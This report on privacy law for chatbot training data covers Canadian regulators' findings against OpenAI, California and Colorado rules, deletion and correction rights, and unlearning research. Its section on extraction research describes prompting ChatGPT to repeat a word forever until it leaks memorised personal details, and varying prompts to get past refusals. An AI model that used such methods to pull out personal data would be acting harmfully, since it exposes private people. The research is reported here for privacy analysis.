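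OpenAI nevertheless violated section 9.1 of the Act with respect to account holders. Since September 2023, that section has required companies that collect personal information through an app or online service with privacy settings to make the most confidential option the default. ChatGPT had a setting that controlled whether OpenAI could train on a user's chats, and it allowed training by default. The CAI reasoned that not allowing training was the more confidential option, so it had to be the default.

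OpenAI offered several arguments against this reading:

- Training is a secondary use of the chats, and the Act allows some secondary uses without consent, such as compatible purposes and research on de-identified information. The CAI answered that section 9.1 applies earlier, at the moment of collection, so exceptions for later uses cannot displace it.
- Users take a positive step when they click "continue" and accept the terms. The CAI replied that this gives them a choice between using the service and not using it, whereas the legislature wanted them to choose whether to loosen their privacy settings.
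- "Confidentiality" concerns who can see information, not what a company does with it internally. The CAI read the term more broadly, to cover collection, use and retention, and added that a trained model might in some cases disclose a user's information to other people anyway.

The third argument is OpenAI's best. Both sides relied on the background papers to the 2020 reform bill, which partly support each. The minister's memorandum explains default protection as keeping information from an indeterminate number of people, which is close to OpenAI's meaning. But it also describes privacy settings as "primarily" about sharing data, which implies that they can concern other things. The CAI could add that courts read laws protecting the public generously, and that the English text of the section uses the term "privacy settings". The joint report cites no court ruling on the point, so the CAI's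 reading could still be challenged.

Another weakness in the wording is that the section applies only to products that have privacy settings, so on a literal reading a company could avoid it by offering none. The company would still have to tell users that they may withdraw consent, and would then need a way to honour withdrawals.

The default matters because few people change it. If a negligible share of users opt out when training is on, few would probably opt in when it is off, and a developer that followed the reading of the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) might lose most of its Quebec chats as training data. The CAI's *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026) makes four recommendations to OpenAI, including turning training off by default. The CAI did not order this change, but it kept the option of doing so.

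### What OpenAI promised to do

OpenAI did not promise to change the default. Its commitments on chats concern what it tells people, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish a blog post in English and French telling Canadians, among other things, that OpenAI may review chats and train on them |
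| 6 August 2026 | Expand a help article on how it develops its models; show people without an account the notice about training and sensitive information before their first prompt |
| 6 November 2026 | Make data exports easier to read; confirm controls on retired datasets; test a safeguard for the children and other minor relatives of public figures |
| Every quarter | Report to the regulators, with evidence, until it has met every commitment |

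The regulators had asked for a permanent, conspicuous notice in the ChatGPT interface about the consequences of disclosing sensitive information, but OpenAI agreed only to a notice before the first prompt for people without accounts.

OpenAI kept the May promise, since paNOW reported a company spokesperson's statement that the blog post was out. It also appears to have kept the promise about the help article. In April 2025, OpenAI described *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* as an overview of the publicly available information behind the models. The expanded version also covers the stages of development, the safeguards at each stage, and other kinds of training information. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether the company met the deadline for the notice to people without accounts, or the three November deadlines, because it committed to sending its progress reports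 to the regulators, not to publishing them.

OpenAI has not changed its default of training on ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026, two months before the joint report, its *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The expanded help article still refers users to instructions for opting out. Users can also open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use to improve its models as long as it remains temporary.

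### What California requires

California relies on notice. The CCPA requires a business to tell consumers, at or before collection, what categories of personal information it collects, why, how long it will keep them, and whether it sells or shares them. A chatbot provider can meet much of this duty by stating clearly that it trains on chats.

CalPrivacy's regulations also limit a business to using the information in ways the consumer would reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Any other use requires consent. Under the regulations, reasonable expectations depend on the relationship between the consumer and the business, the type and amount of information, how the business obtained it, how clear and prominent its disclosures were, and how obvious it is that other companies are involved. In one example,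 users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location.

Whether a person who asks a chatbot to redraft a letter expects the developer to train on the letter depends heavily on what the developer has told them. A notice on the screen would count for more than a sentence deep in a help page. California's test thus resembles the one the three Canadian offices applied, but a developer in California can go further towards meeting it through disclosure alone. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so the regulator has some ground to object even after good disclosure.

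The CCPA gives consumers no general right to stop a business from using their information to train its own models. The right to opt out covers selling information or sharing it for advertising across different companies' services, and a developer that uses chats only for its own training does neither. CalPrivacy's November 2024 draft rules would have let people opt out of the use of their information to train certain kinds of automated decision-making technology, but the agency removed that right in 2025 and kept only the duty to assess risks. The training opt-outs that developers offer Californians are therefore largely voluntary, though they help show that users had a choice and knew what to expect.

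Consumers may also limit the use of sensitive information, such as details about health, religion or sexual orientation, but the exceptions to this right help developers. A business may still use sensitive information to improve its own service, and the right applies only if the business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about the person. A developer can argue that it uses chats about depression to improve the model's answers, not to learn which users are depressed. This argument is weaker if the developer also uses chats to personalise the service, since a chatbot that stores details of a user's illness is keeping a record of that person's characteristics.

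Colorado's law is stricter on this point as written, because it requires consent for sensitive data and does not accept agreement to broad terms of use as consent. But a developer there would probably rely on the clause that protects internal research to develop products.

### What developers' privacy policies disclose

How far users can base their expectations on a company's disclosures depends on their quality. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the disclosures of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect whatever else the company showed new users. They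 coded the resulting 28 documents by hand to avoid the errors language models might make. They drew their categories mainly from the CCPA, and a second team member reviewed each coder's work.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default.

| Developer | Default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trains, according to a notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Yes | Unclear |
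| Anthropic | Trains, after a 2025 change | Yes | No; five years, or 30 days after an opt-out | No accounts |
| Google | Trains | Yes, but not clearly explained | No; 18 months unless the user changes it | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta | Trains | Not specified | Yes | Probably trains |
| Microsoft | Trains | Yes | No | Does not train if the user is signed in |
| OpenAI | Trains | Yes | Yes | Probably trains |

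The table simplifies some of the evidence. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova. They also found that every company seems to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, and that Google keeps human-reviewed chats for three years. "Probably trains" is their inference about companies that accept users aged 13 and over but don't say that they treat minors differently. The study shows what companies wrote, not what they did with the data, and most of it dates from May 2025.

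Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats with its Claude model only if the user had explicitly opted in, which is roughly what the CAI says Quebec law requires. It then switched to training on chats unless users opt out. Stanford (2025) described the change as quiet, and King, the study's lead author, said users of these systems should "absolutely" worry about their privacy. The earlier policy shows that a leading developer could operate without training on chats by default, at least for a time, but the reversal suggests that a developer acting alone has a commercial reason not to.

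Users also have to look in several places for this information. For OpenAI alone, the researchers had to read six documents, including a data-processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. The CCPA requires a privacy policy to comprehensively describe a company's practices, and the researchers questioned whether a main policy can meet that standard when important facts are in subsidiary pages. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and addresses, from chats before training. The remaining context can reveal more than those identifiers, since a person who asks for advice about living with HIV, for example, may also explain how they contracted it.

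Developers' privacy policies can improve under pressure. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), product releases and regulatory actions account for most changes to these policies, but the policies remain vague and require college-level reading ability.

Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut's consumer privacy law has required a company's privacy notice to state whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. A company can no longer omit the subject, as Amazon did in 2025, or avoid a plain answer by saying that it "may" use personal data this way. The rule also covers companies that sell personal data for training but build no models. However, it does not require companies to say which data they use or to offer an opt-out, and a company that discloses these practices can continue them. The disclosure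 may be most useful as evidence, because a regulator can compare it with what the company actually does.

In its summary under California's separate training-data law, OpenAI already lists information from users among its sources.

### When a developer handles another company's data

OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they choose to share it. King and colleagues found that other developers also typically exclude business data from training. They described this as a two-tier system in which paying organisations are protected by default, while consumers must seek out the same protection or cannot get it.

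A developer that processes a bank's customer chats on the bank's behalf is a service provider under the CCPA and may use the information only for limited purposes. These include building or improving the quality of the service it provides to the bank, even if the contract does not mention that purpose, as long as the developer does not use the information to perform services for somebody else. CalPrivacy gives the example of an email marketing company, which may study how one client's customers respond to emails and offer the resulting improvements to all its clients, but may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

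It is unclear which side of this line model training falls on. A model that has learned from the bank's chats to handle complaints more politely resembles the improved marketing service, but one that can repeat a bank customer's details to a retailer's customers is more like the reused mailing list. Careful filtering would therefore protect the people concerned and strengthen the developer's legal position. A developer that goes beyond the permitted uses loses its status as a service provider, and the bank may then have sold or shared its customers' information without offering them an opt-out.

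Quebec is more restrictive because it requires a contract that limits a contractor to using the information only for the contracted work and bars the contractor from keeping it. Training a general model on that information would ordinarily serve the contractor's own purposes, so it would need another legal basis.

### Wiretapping claims over AI vendors

The strongest pressure on vendors in California comes from the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which forbids anyone from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Individuals can sue for $5,000 per violation, whereas the CCPA lets them sue only over certain data breaches. The law does not treat a party to a conversation as an eavesdropper, so a company may generally listen to its own customer calls without breaking this part of the Act. The dispute is whether the company's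 software vendor counts as part of it or as an outsider.

Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor that records communications on a client's website is a third party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court found that the vendor was not a third party because it did not use the data for its own purposes, and compared it to a tape recorder in the client's hands. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge treated a vendor as a third party if it was capable of using the communications for other purposes, whether or not it had done so.

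*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to AI. The plaintiffs had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Ticketmaster, which used Google's call-centre software to transcribe conversations and suggest replies to the human agent. They alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. Google pointed to terms that prevented it from training on customers' data without their permission. The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the alleged capability was enough at that stage. Later that year another judge of the same court let a claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for restaurants such as Domino's. The plaintiff alleged that the company used callers' conversations to improve its own products, which would make it a third party even under the narrower view.

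These rulings decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Plaintiffs still have to prove that a vendor read the communication while it was in transit, which can be difficult. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the shoe company Converse because the plaintiff had no evidence that Salesforce, which supplied the chat feature on Converse's website, had read messages in transit. A vendor that stores finished transcripts and trains on them months later has a better defence than one whose model interprets each sentence as the caller speaks.

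The capability test is a problem for frontier developers that exclude business data from training by default but let customers opt in, because they still have a way to use that data, much as Google did. To be safe under the strictest reading, a developer would have to make reuse impossible, or the business would have to get every caller's consent before the model starts processing the call. This problem arises only when the developer handles conversations on someone else's behalf. When people type directly into the developer's own chatbot, the developer is a party to the conversation, and this part of the wiretapping law does not prevent it from training on what they say.

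## Access, correction and deletion once a model is trained

The rights to see, correct and delete personal information apply to what a company holds. A developer may hold such information in its users' account records, in its training datasets and in the model itself. Whether a model holds personal information is disputed. If it does not, a request can cover only the account records and datasets.

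### Does a model contain personal information?

OpenAI told the four Canadian regulators that its models "do not contain or store copies" of the information they learned from. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and the company keeps no record of which text changed which weight. On this view, a person can ask OpenAI to remove a web page from a dataset or to stop ChatGPT from repeating it, but the model contains no copy to delete.

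An early version of California's Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the CCPA in 2024, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a coalition of industry associations objected that weights are only mathematical values, contain no personal data, and would make access and deletion requests difficult or impossible to handle. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that generative models can reproduce long stretches of their training data. She compared a language model to a .zip file and argued that a business could compress personal information into a model and pass it to a buyer.

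Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still joined a request for a veto, objecting that the bill did not define "AI systems" and would create confusion where none had existed. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, according to the *California privacy AI legislation tracker*.

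The amendment's current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), provides that personal information "can exist in various formats", including such AI systems. Staff of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) described an earlier version as underscoring this point. The clause concerns the form that information takes, so information the CCPA already protects stays protected inside a model, but a public post that falls outside the CCPA does not become protected.

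As originally written, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1008 would have stopped treating information gathered by automated mass extraction as "publicly available", which would have brought much scraped text under the CCPA. The industry coalition argued that public information stays public however it is collected, and that the change would violate the First Amendment. She agreed to drop the provision. AB 1008 therefore matters most for users' chats, leaked records and posts to restricted audiences.

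The switch from "weights" to "systems" may also help developers. A chatbot is a system made up of a model and the filters around it, so a developer could argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is not capable of outputting a person's details, even if the weights encode them. The argument would fail if someone found a prompt that got past the filter.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German regulator, reached the opposite conclusion under the GDPR in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It held that a language model stores no personal data, so rights of access, correction and erasure apply to what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot produces, but not to the model itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* describes the question as complex and evolving, with a range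 of views among regulators and experts.

### What researchers have extracted from models

The claim that models hold no copies is testable, because researchers can try to get the training text back out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from GPT-3.5, one of the two models that the Canadian regulators examined. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever until it began to produce other text, which they compared with a large collection of web data. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched word for word. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

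OpenAI gave the regulators more reassuring results from an internal evaluation, in which GPT-3.5 was 98% effective at blocking private or sensitive information and GPT-4 was 100% effective. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners noted that OpenAI had not corroborated this. OpenAI's results and the earlier one could still both be correct, since a model may refuse a direct request for someone's address but release it in response to an unusual prompt.

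Later studies used books, which are easier to check than personal details. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, that probability was above 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. However, the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

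In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots with their safeguards in place. They prompted each model with the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue, sometimes after varying the first prompt many times to get past a refusal. They recovered 95.8% of a book nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first Harry Potter book, the figures were 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3, and neither model required varying the first prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and they recovered only 4%.

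OpenAI's statement is therefore wrong as a general claim about language models, because a model that can reproduce most of a novel must encode the novel in some form. OpenAI's own model did best in the last study, but a model can refuse to continue a text it has memorised.

These results do not mean that a model can recite a forum post about a private person, because famous books appear many times in training data and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Models can also memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) describes training hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and estimates that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each example and relied more on general patterns. This fits OpenAI's narrower argument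 to the regulators that a private person's details are unlikely to appear in an answer because they occur so rarely in the data. But the GPT-3.5 experiment shows that some people are still exposed, and those whose details have been copied across many websites are probably at greatest risk.

### What happens to a request at OpenAI

According to OpenAI, the vast majority of people who ask for access want the data in their own ChatGPT accounts. Logged-in users can download it with an export tool, but the regulators found the files, which had names such as "model_comparisons.json", hard to open and read. The export did not list the other companies that might have received users' information or show whether OpenAI had withheld anything. OpenAI has promised to make the files easier to read and to explain how users can challenge the result.

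Requests about training data go through a longer process, which OpenAI described to the regulators.

**Verification.** OpenAI acts only on information that it can link directly and uniquely to the person asking. Although it said it could check other identifiers if they were specific and verifiable, its only examples were an email address and a telephone number. Much of what people write about each other online includes neither. A post that gives a woman's name, employer and diagnosis could identify her to people in her town and still not meet OpenAI's requirement.

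If OpenAI cannot link the information to the person making the request, for instance because many people share the name, it tells them only whether the name appears in its training datasets. This probably tells someone with a common name little they didn't already know. If the person asks for correction or deletion, OpenAI will neither correct nor block the information. The regulators concluded that OpenAI will often be unable to verify the link, but it gave them no figures on how often this happens.

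Even a verified identifier is hard to look up because the training data has no index. OpenAI's engineers have to build a custom search for each request, which takes considerable computing power. The text around a match may also concern someone else, and OpenAI has to avoid disclosing it. If the search covers only data that has passed through the company's masking filter, it may find nothing while the raw data still contains the details.

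OpenAI reviews correction and deletion requests case by case. For a correction, it asks for links to the relevant chats and enough detail to show that the statement is wrong, then checks whether the model produces it. This assumes that the person has seen the statement, but ChatGPT may tell an employer something false about an applicant who never learns of it. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, a later check may also fail to reproduce the error. For deletion, OpenAI also considers whether the person is a public figure, which it generally judges by their online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. It may refuse to remove information that is part of a public figure's "persona". The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge whether this process works or is appropriate.

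If OpenAI confirms an error, it may try to correct the model through fine-tuning. If that is not possible, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters then check prompts and ChatGPT's answers for those details and stop the model from responding when they find them. The regulators accepted that blocking may be the only workable alternative to correction, because there is no database of facts to edit.

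A blocklist hides information without removing it from the model. A filter that looks for a name can miss a misspelling, or a question that describes the person without naming them. OpenAI can also apply its blocklist only where it runs the model itself. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, and it cannot add names to the filters on other people's copies.

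**Future training.** OpenAI also excludes the person's verified details from later training runs. This does not change existing models, but developers replace their models often, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exclusion may take effect within a few years. It depends on OpenAI finding the text that contains those details, and a passage that describes the person without them would stay in the data.

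OpenAI's newest measure for corrections is to prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned, so that it answers from current pages. OpenAI said this "effectively addresses" the risk of inaccurate answers, but that is true only if the pages are accurate. If a false accusation is still online, the model may find it and repeat it with a link that makes it look better supported. The regulators also found that GPT-4 disclosed more personal information when it browsed the web than GPT-3.5 did without browsing.

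OpenAI can now block a single detail about a public figure, such as a false claim about a senator, and leave the rest available in ChatGPT. The regulators did not record a similar option for private individuals, who arguably need it more.

The regulators found that OpenAI had failed to meet its duties on access, correction and deletion for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The OPC then accepted OpenAI's new measures as adequate for the future. On access, it reasoned that information OpenAI cannot uniquely associate with someone "may not constitute the individual's personal information". This reasoning is the weakest part of its decision, because it ties a legal definition to what one company can find. Others may be able to identify the person from the text even if OpenAI cannot. In a footnote to that sentence, the regulators point out that under Quebec's Act, information stops being personal only when it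 no longer allows anyone to identify the person directly or indirectly.

### Why removing one person from the weights is hard

In their preliminary report, the four offices recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they no longer used information collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI replied that untraining them was not currently feasible.

The difficulty comes from the way training works. A developer feeds the model text in batches. After each batch, it calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors and makes a small adjustment:

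new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the errors on that batch grow fastest, and it depends on the weights at that moment. Suppose a page about a woman named Ana is in batch 1,000. It slightly changes the weights, which changes the gradients for batch 1,001 and every later batch. Subtracting the adjustment from batch 1,000 at the end would not undo those later effects, and it would also remove what the model learned from the rest of the batch.

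Retraining the model from scratch without Ana's page would remove the page's influence completely, but doing so for every request would be too expensive for a frontier model. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, that aim to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the deleted text. A common one trains the model to do worse on that text while keeping its performance on other text.

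*TOFU* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, tests methods for removing information about particular people from a trained model. To know exactly what the models had learned about each person, the researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. They then tried to remove some of the authors and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods worked well.

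In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases information or only suppresses it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on the others, which it could not have guessed from the facts it was given. This suggests that much of the information had only been suppressed. Their results also suggest that tests on facts added through fine-tuning, as in *TOFU*, may overstate how robust unlearning is for facts learned in pre-training, where most scraped personal information enters the model.

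Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing a model is a simpler way to reverse unlearning. Quantization stores weights with less precision to save memory, and many people who run models themselves do it routinely. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That rose to 83% after the researchers quantized the models to four bits.

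Unlearning can stop a model from giving an answer in researchers' tests, but those tests can't rule out that another prompt or a modification to the model would bring the answer back. For a privacy regulator, unlearning is therefore closer to a blocklist than to deletion. Even with a better method, OpenAI would still have its verification problem, because it would have to find the text about Ana before unlearning that text.

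### How accurate are statements about people?

Correction deals with one error at a time, after someone notices it. Canadian privacy laws also impose a general duty of accuracy. Under PIPEDA, personal information must be as accurate as its purpose requires, and Alberta's test is similar. British Columbia's duty applies if the organisation is likely to use the information in a decision about the person or disclose it to another organisation.

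None of these laws requires every answer to be correct. The regulators reasoned that a mistake in a wedding speech matters less than one made when assessing a job application, so users need to know how much they can rely on ChatGPT. The regulators asked OpenAI how accurate its models' statements about people were.

OpenAI eventually confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about individuals. Its only evaluations in this area concerned false criminal claims about certain people. It had tested GPT-4 in nine areas, including history, mathematics and code, and judged 70–80% of its answers accurate on average. GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower. OpenAI said that these tests did not assess the accuracy of personal information. It pointed instead to an outside study that gave ChatGPT a 3% hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes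 things up, but that study tested only how well models summarised a document they were given.

The regulators found errors of this kind in their tests. ChatGPT wrongly told them that an academic had worked on a research project, and repeated the claim when they asked it to confirm. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey text below the input box, not next to the answers. GPT-3.5 never provided sources, and GPT-4 did so only when it searched the web.

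The OPC and Alberta found that OpenAI had breached its duty of accuracy. British Columbia found a breach only where someone had used an output to make a decision about a person, or where OpenAI had disclosed the output to another organisation. Quebec's duty covers information used to make decisions about people, and the CAI saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in this way.

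OpenAI has since begun to publish relevant tests. One, PersonQA, asks questions about people based on publicly accessible facts, without letting the model search the web. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model, to 70% for GPT-4.5, with an average of 41% across the models tested. For GPT-5, OpenAI used tests that look for errors in longer answers. It reported these hallucination rates for the version that reasons before it answers:

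| Test | Example | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | The relationship between Edison and Tesla | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects (including people and places) | "Who is Xochitl Gomez?" | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore | A biography of the architect Samuel Oboh | 1.0% | 3.7% |

OpenAI said that this model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its earlier o3 model. The results are much better, but they cannot be compared directly with the PersonQA scores because the tests differ. FActScore also covers only notable people, and models have plenty of text about them to learn from. A private person with three mentions online is a harder case, and a developer could not build a good test for such cases without first compiling accurate facts about private people.

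The regulators had recommended that OpenAI measure the accuracy of personal information and display the result in a more prominent disclaimer. They also wanted source links for personal information, with a warning on any fact that lacked one. OpenAI committed only to adding a link in its blog post for Canadians to its help article on ChatGPT's truthfulness. The OPC accepted this, along with the new tests, web search and the masking filter, but noted that web search does not fully solve the problem because it is not always active.

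### One deletion request in Quebec and California

Suppose an accountant named David Nguyen went bankrupt in 2014. A former business partner wrote about it on a public forum, giving Nguyen's name, profession and town but no email address or phone number. ChatGPT's answers about Nguyen now sometimes include the bankruptcy, and he asks OpenAI to delete this information.

Thousands of people share his name, so under the process it described, OpenAI would probably tell him only that the name appears in its training data. It would not add him to the blocklist or exclude the post from future training. He could strengthen his request by sending the address of the forum page and a link to the chat, but OpenAI might not accept these as proof that the post is about him.

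If he lives in Quebec, he can argue that the post is personal information because his name, town and profession together probably identify him, even if OpenAI's own search cannot tell him from others with the same name. Quebec has no general right to deletion, but its Civil Code lets people have information removed from a file if it is outdated or not justified by the file's purpose. OpenAI could object that a training dataset is not a file about him.

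Section 28.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act suits his case better. It lets him require a company to stop disseminating information if doing so breaks the law, or if it causes him an injury that outweighs the public's interest in knowing. The public has little interest in a private accountant's old bankruptcy, and the CAI has already found that OpenAI lacked valid consent to communicate scraped information through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under the injury test, the remedy must go no further than necessary, so it could cover answers that link this accountant to the bankruptcy but not every answer about anyone called David Nguyen. OpenAI has already built that kind of targeted block for public figures.

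If OpenAI refuses or does not answer within 30 days, he can take the dispute to the CAI, which decides case by case. The CAI has said that OpenAI's technical problems may amount to a "serious practical difficulty" in some access cases. That could help the company resist a demand for copies of the training text, but it is a weaker defense against a demand that ChatGPT stop repeating one claim.

In California, his request fails earlier. The California Civil Code's *Consumers' Right to Delete Personal Information* covers only information that a business "has collected from the consumer", and OpenAI collected the post from a forum. AB 1008 does not help, because it changes which formats can count as personal information, not which sources the deletion right covers. The post may not be personal information at all if he told his partner about the bankruptcy without asking them to keep it private.

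California also has a platform that sends a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, according to PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform*. They have had to comply with these requests since 1 August 2026. An AI developer also collects information about strangers, but it sells access to a model, which may not be the same as selling the information.

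His position would be stronger if he had told ChatGPT about the bankruptcy himself, because OpenAI would then have collected the information from him and his login would prove who he was. Under *Requests to Delete* in the California Code of Regulations, a business must either erase the information from its systems, except archives and backups, or deidentify or aggregate it. OpenAI says it deletes the conversations in a closed account within 30 days, with some exceptions. But for up to three years it keeps the detached and filtered chats that it uses for training. It could argue that these copies are deidentified, which would be doubtful if the text still included his profession, his town and the year. AB 1008 would let him extend his request to the model if he could show that the system could output his story.

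If the bankruptcy had never happened, he could instead ask for a correction, a right that also covers information not collected from him. *Requests to Correct* in the California Code of Regulations would still let OpenAI refuse if it could not verify his identity, or if it decided on the totality of the circumstances that the claim was more likely than not accurate. The California Privacy Protection Agency says businesses must now also tell the consumer where they got inaccurate information, or tell the source that it is wrong. If the claim came from the forum, that could help him get the post corrected. If the model invented it, there would be no source to contact, and he would have to rely on OpenAI to keep the claim out of ChatGPT's answers.

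## When a law on automated decisions covers a general-purpose model

A false or outdated claim about a person does the most damage when a lender or employer acts on it, and laws on automated decisions apply at that point. They regulate how a company uses software, regardless of what kind it is. The same model can therefore be covered when a manager uses it to score job candidates but not when the manager uses it to redraft an email. The deployer, meaning the company using the model, owes most of the duties.

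The number of companies a law on automated decisions covers depends on how much software must contribute to a decision for the law to apply. In comments on California's draft regulations, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF 2025), a think tank, described a spectrum from tools with a minor role to systems that determine the outcome with little or no human input. A company can avoid a law that covers only fully automated decisions by adding a person to the process, while a law that covers any software with real influence on a decision applies to a good deal of ordinary office work.

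### The four tests

Section 12.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act applies when a company makes a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of someone's personal information (Québec Official Publisher, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*). The law firm Torys (2022) took this to mean decisions made without independent human judgment. The section is not limited to particular subjects or to important decisions, so it could cover a suspended loyalty card as well as a refused loan. It does not define how much a person must do for the processing to no longer count as exclusively automated.

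California is more specific. Its definition of ADMT depends on whether the technology serves to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". The word "substantially" adds less than it seems to. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* gives the conditions for involvement, all of which the human reviewer must meet:

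- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output.
- The reviewer analyses the output and weighs it with other information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A November 2024 draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision. CPPA, now called CalPrivacy, also removed all references to artificial intelligence from the drafts. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI, but the agency replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition, including AI.

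The Colorado Privacy Act rules classify profiling by the human's role. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-2.02*, processing is "human involved" if a person gives "meaningful consideration" to the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome. It is "human reviewed" if a person reviews it but does less than that, and "solely automated" if nobody reviews it. Someone who thinks carefully about the output alone could count as involved in Colorado, but probably not in California, where the reviewer must also weigh other information.

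Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) can apply no matter how much of the work a person does. It covers any output that is "a non-de minimis factor" in a decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and that affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. A manager's decision can be covered even if the manager reads every document and disagrees with the software on some points.

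The laws also differ in the kinds of decisions they cover. PYMNTS quotes California's list of "significant decisions", and the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* contain that Act's list.

| Law | Part the software must play | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's Private Sector Act, section 12.1 | The decision rests on it exclusively | Any decision about a person |
| California's ADMT regulations | It replaces human decision-making, with no qualifying human involvement | Finance, housing, education, health care, employment, contract work, pay |
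| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Profiling that contributes to the decision; the human's role determines whether a person can opt out | Finance, housing, education, health care, employment, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services |
| Colorado's 2026 ADMT law | It is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Finance, buying or renting a home, education, health care, employment, insurance, essential government services and benefits |

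Some entries overstate what the laws cover. The Colorado Privacy Act's entry for employment has little effect because the Act largely excludes job applicants and employees. The 2026 law protects them, but only for work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so an app that uses software to choose independent contractors may fall outside it. California's regulations expressly cover contract work. The 2026 law also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms, and it exempts most health-care providers except as employers.

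Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different". From 1 January 2027, a company that operates in both states may have duties in Colorado but none in California for the same decision.

### Colorado's draft rules on influence

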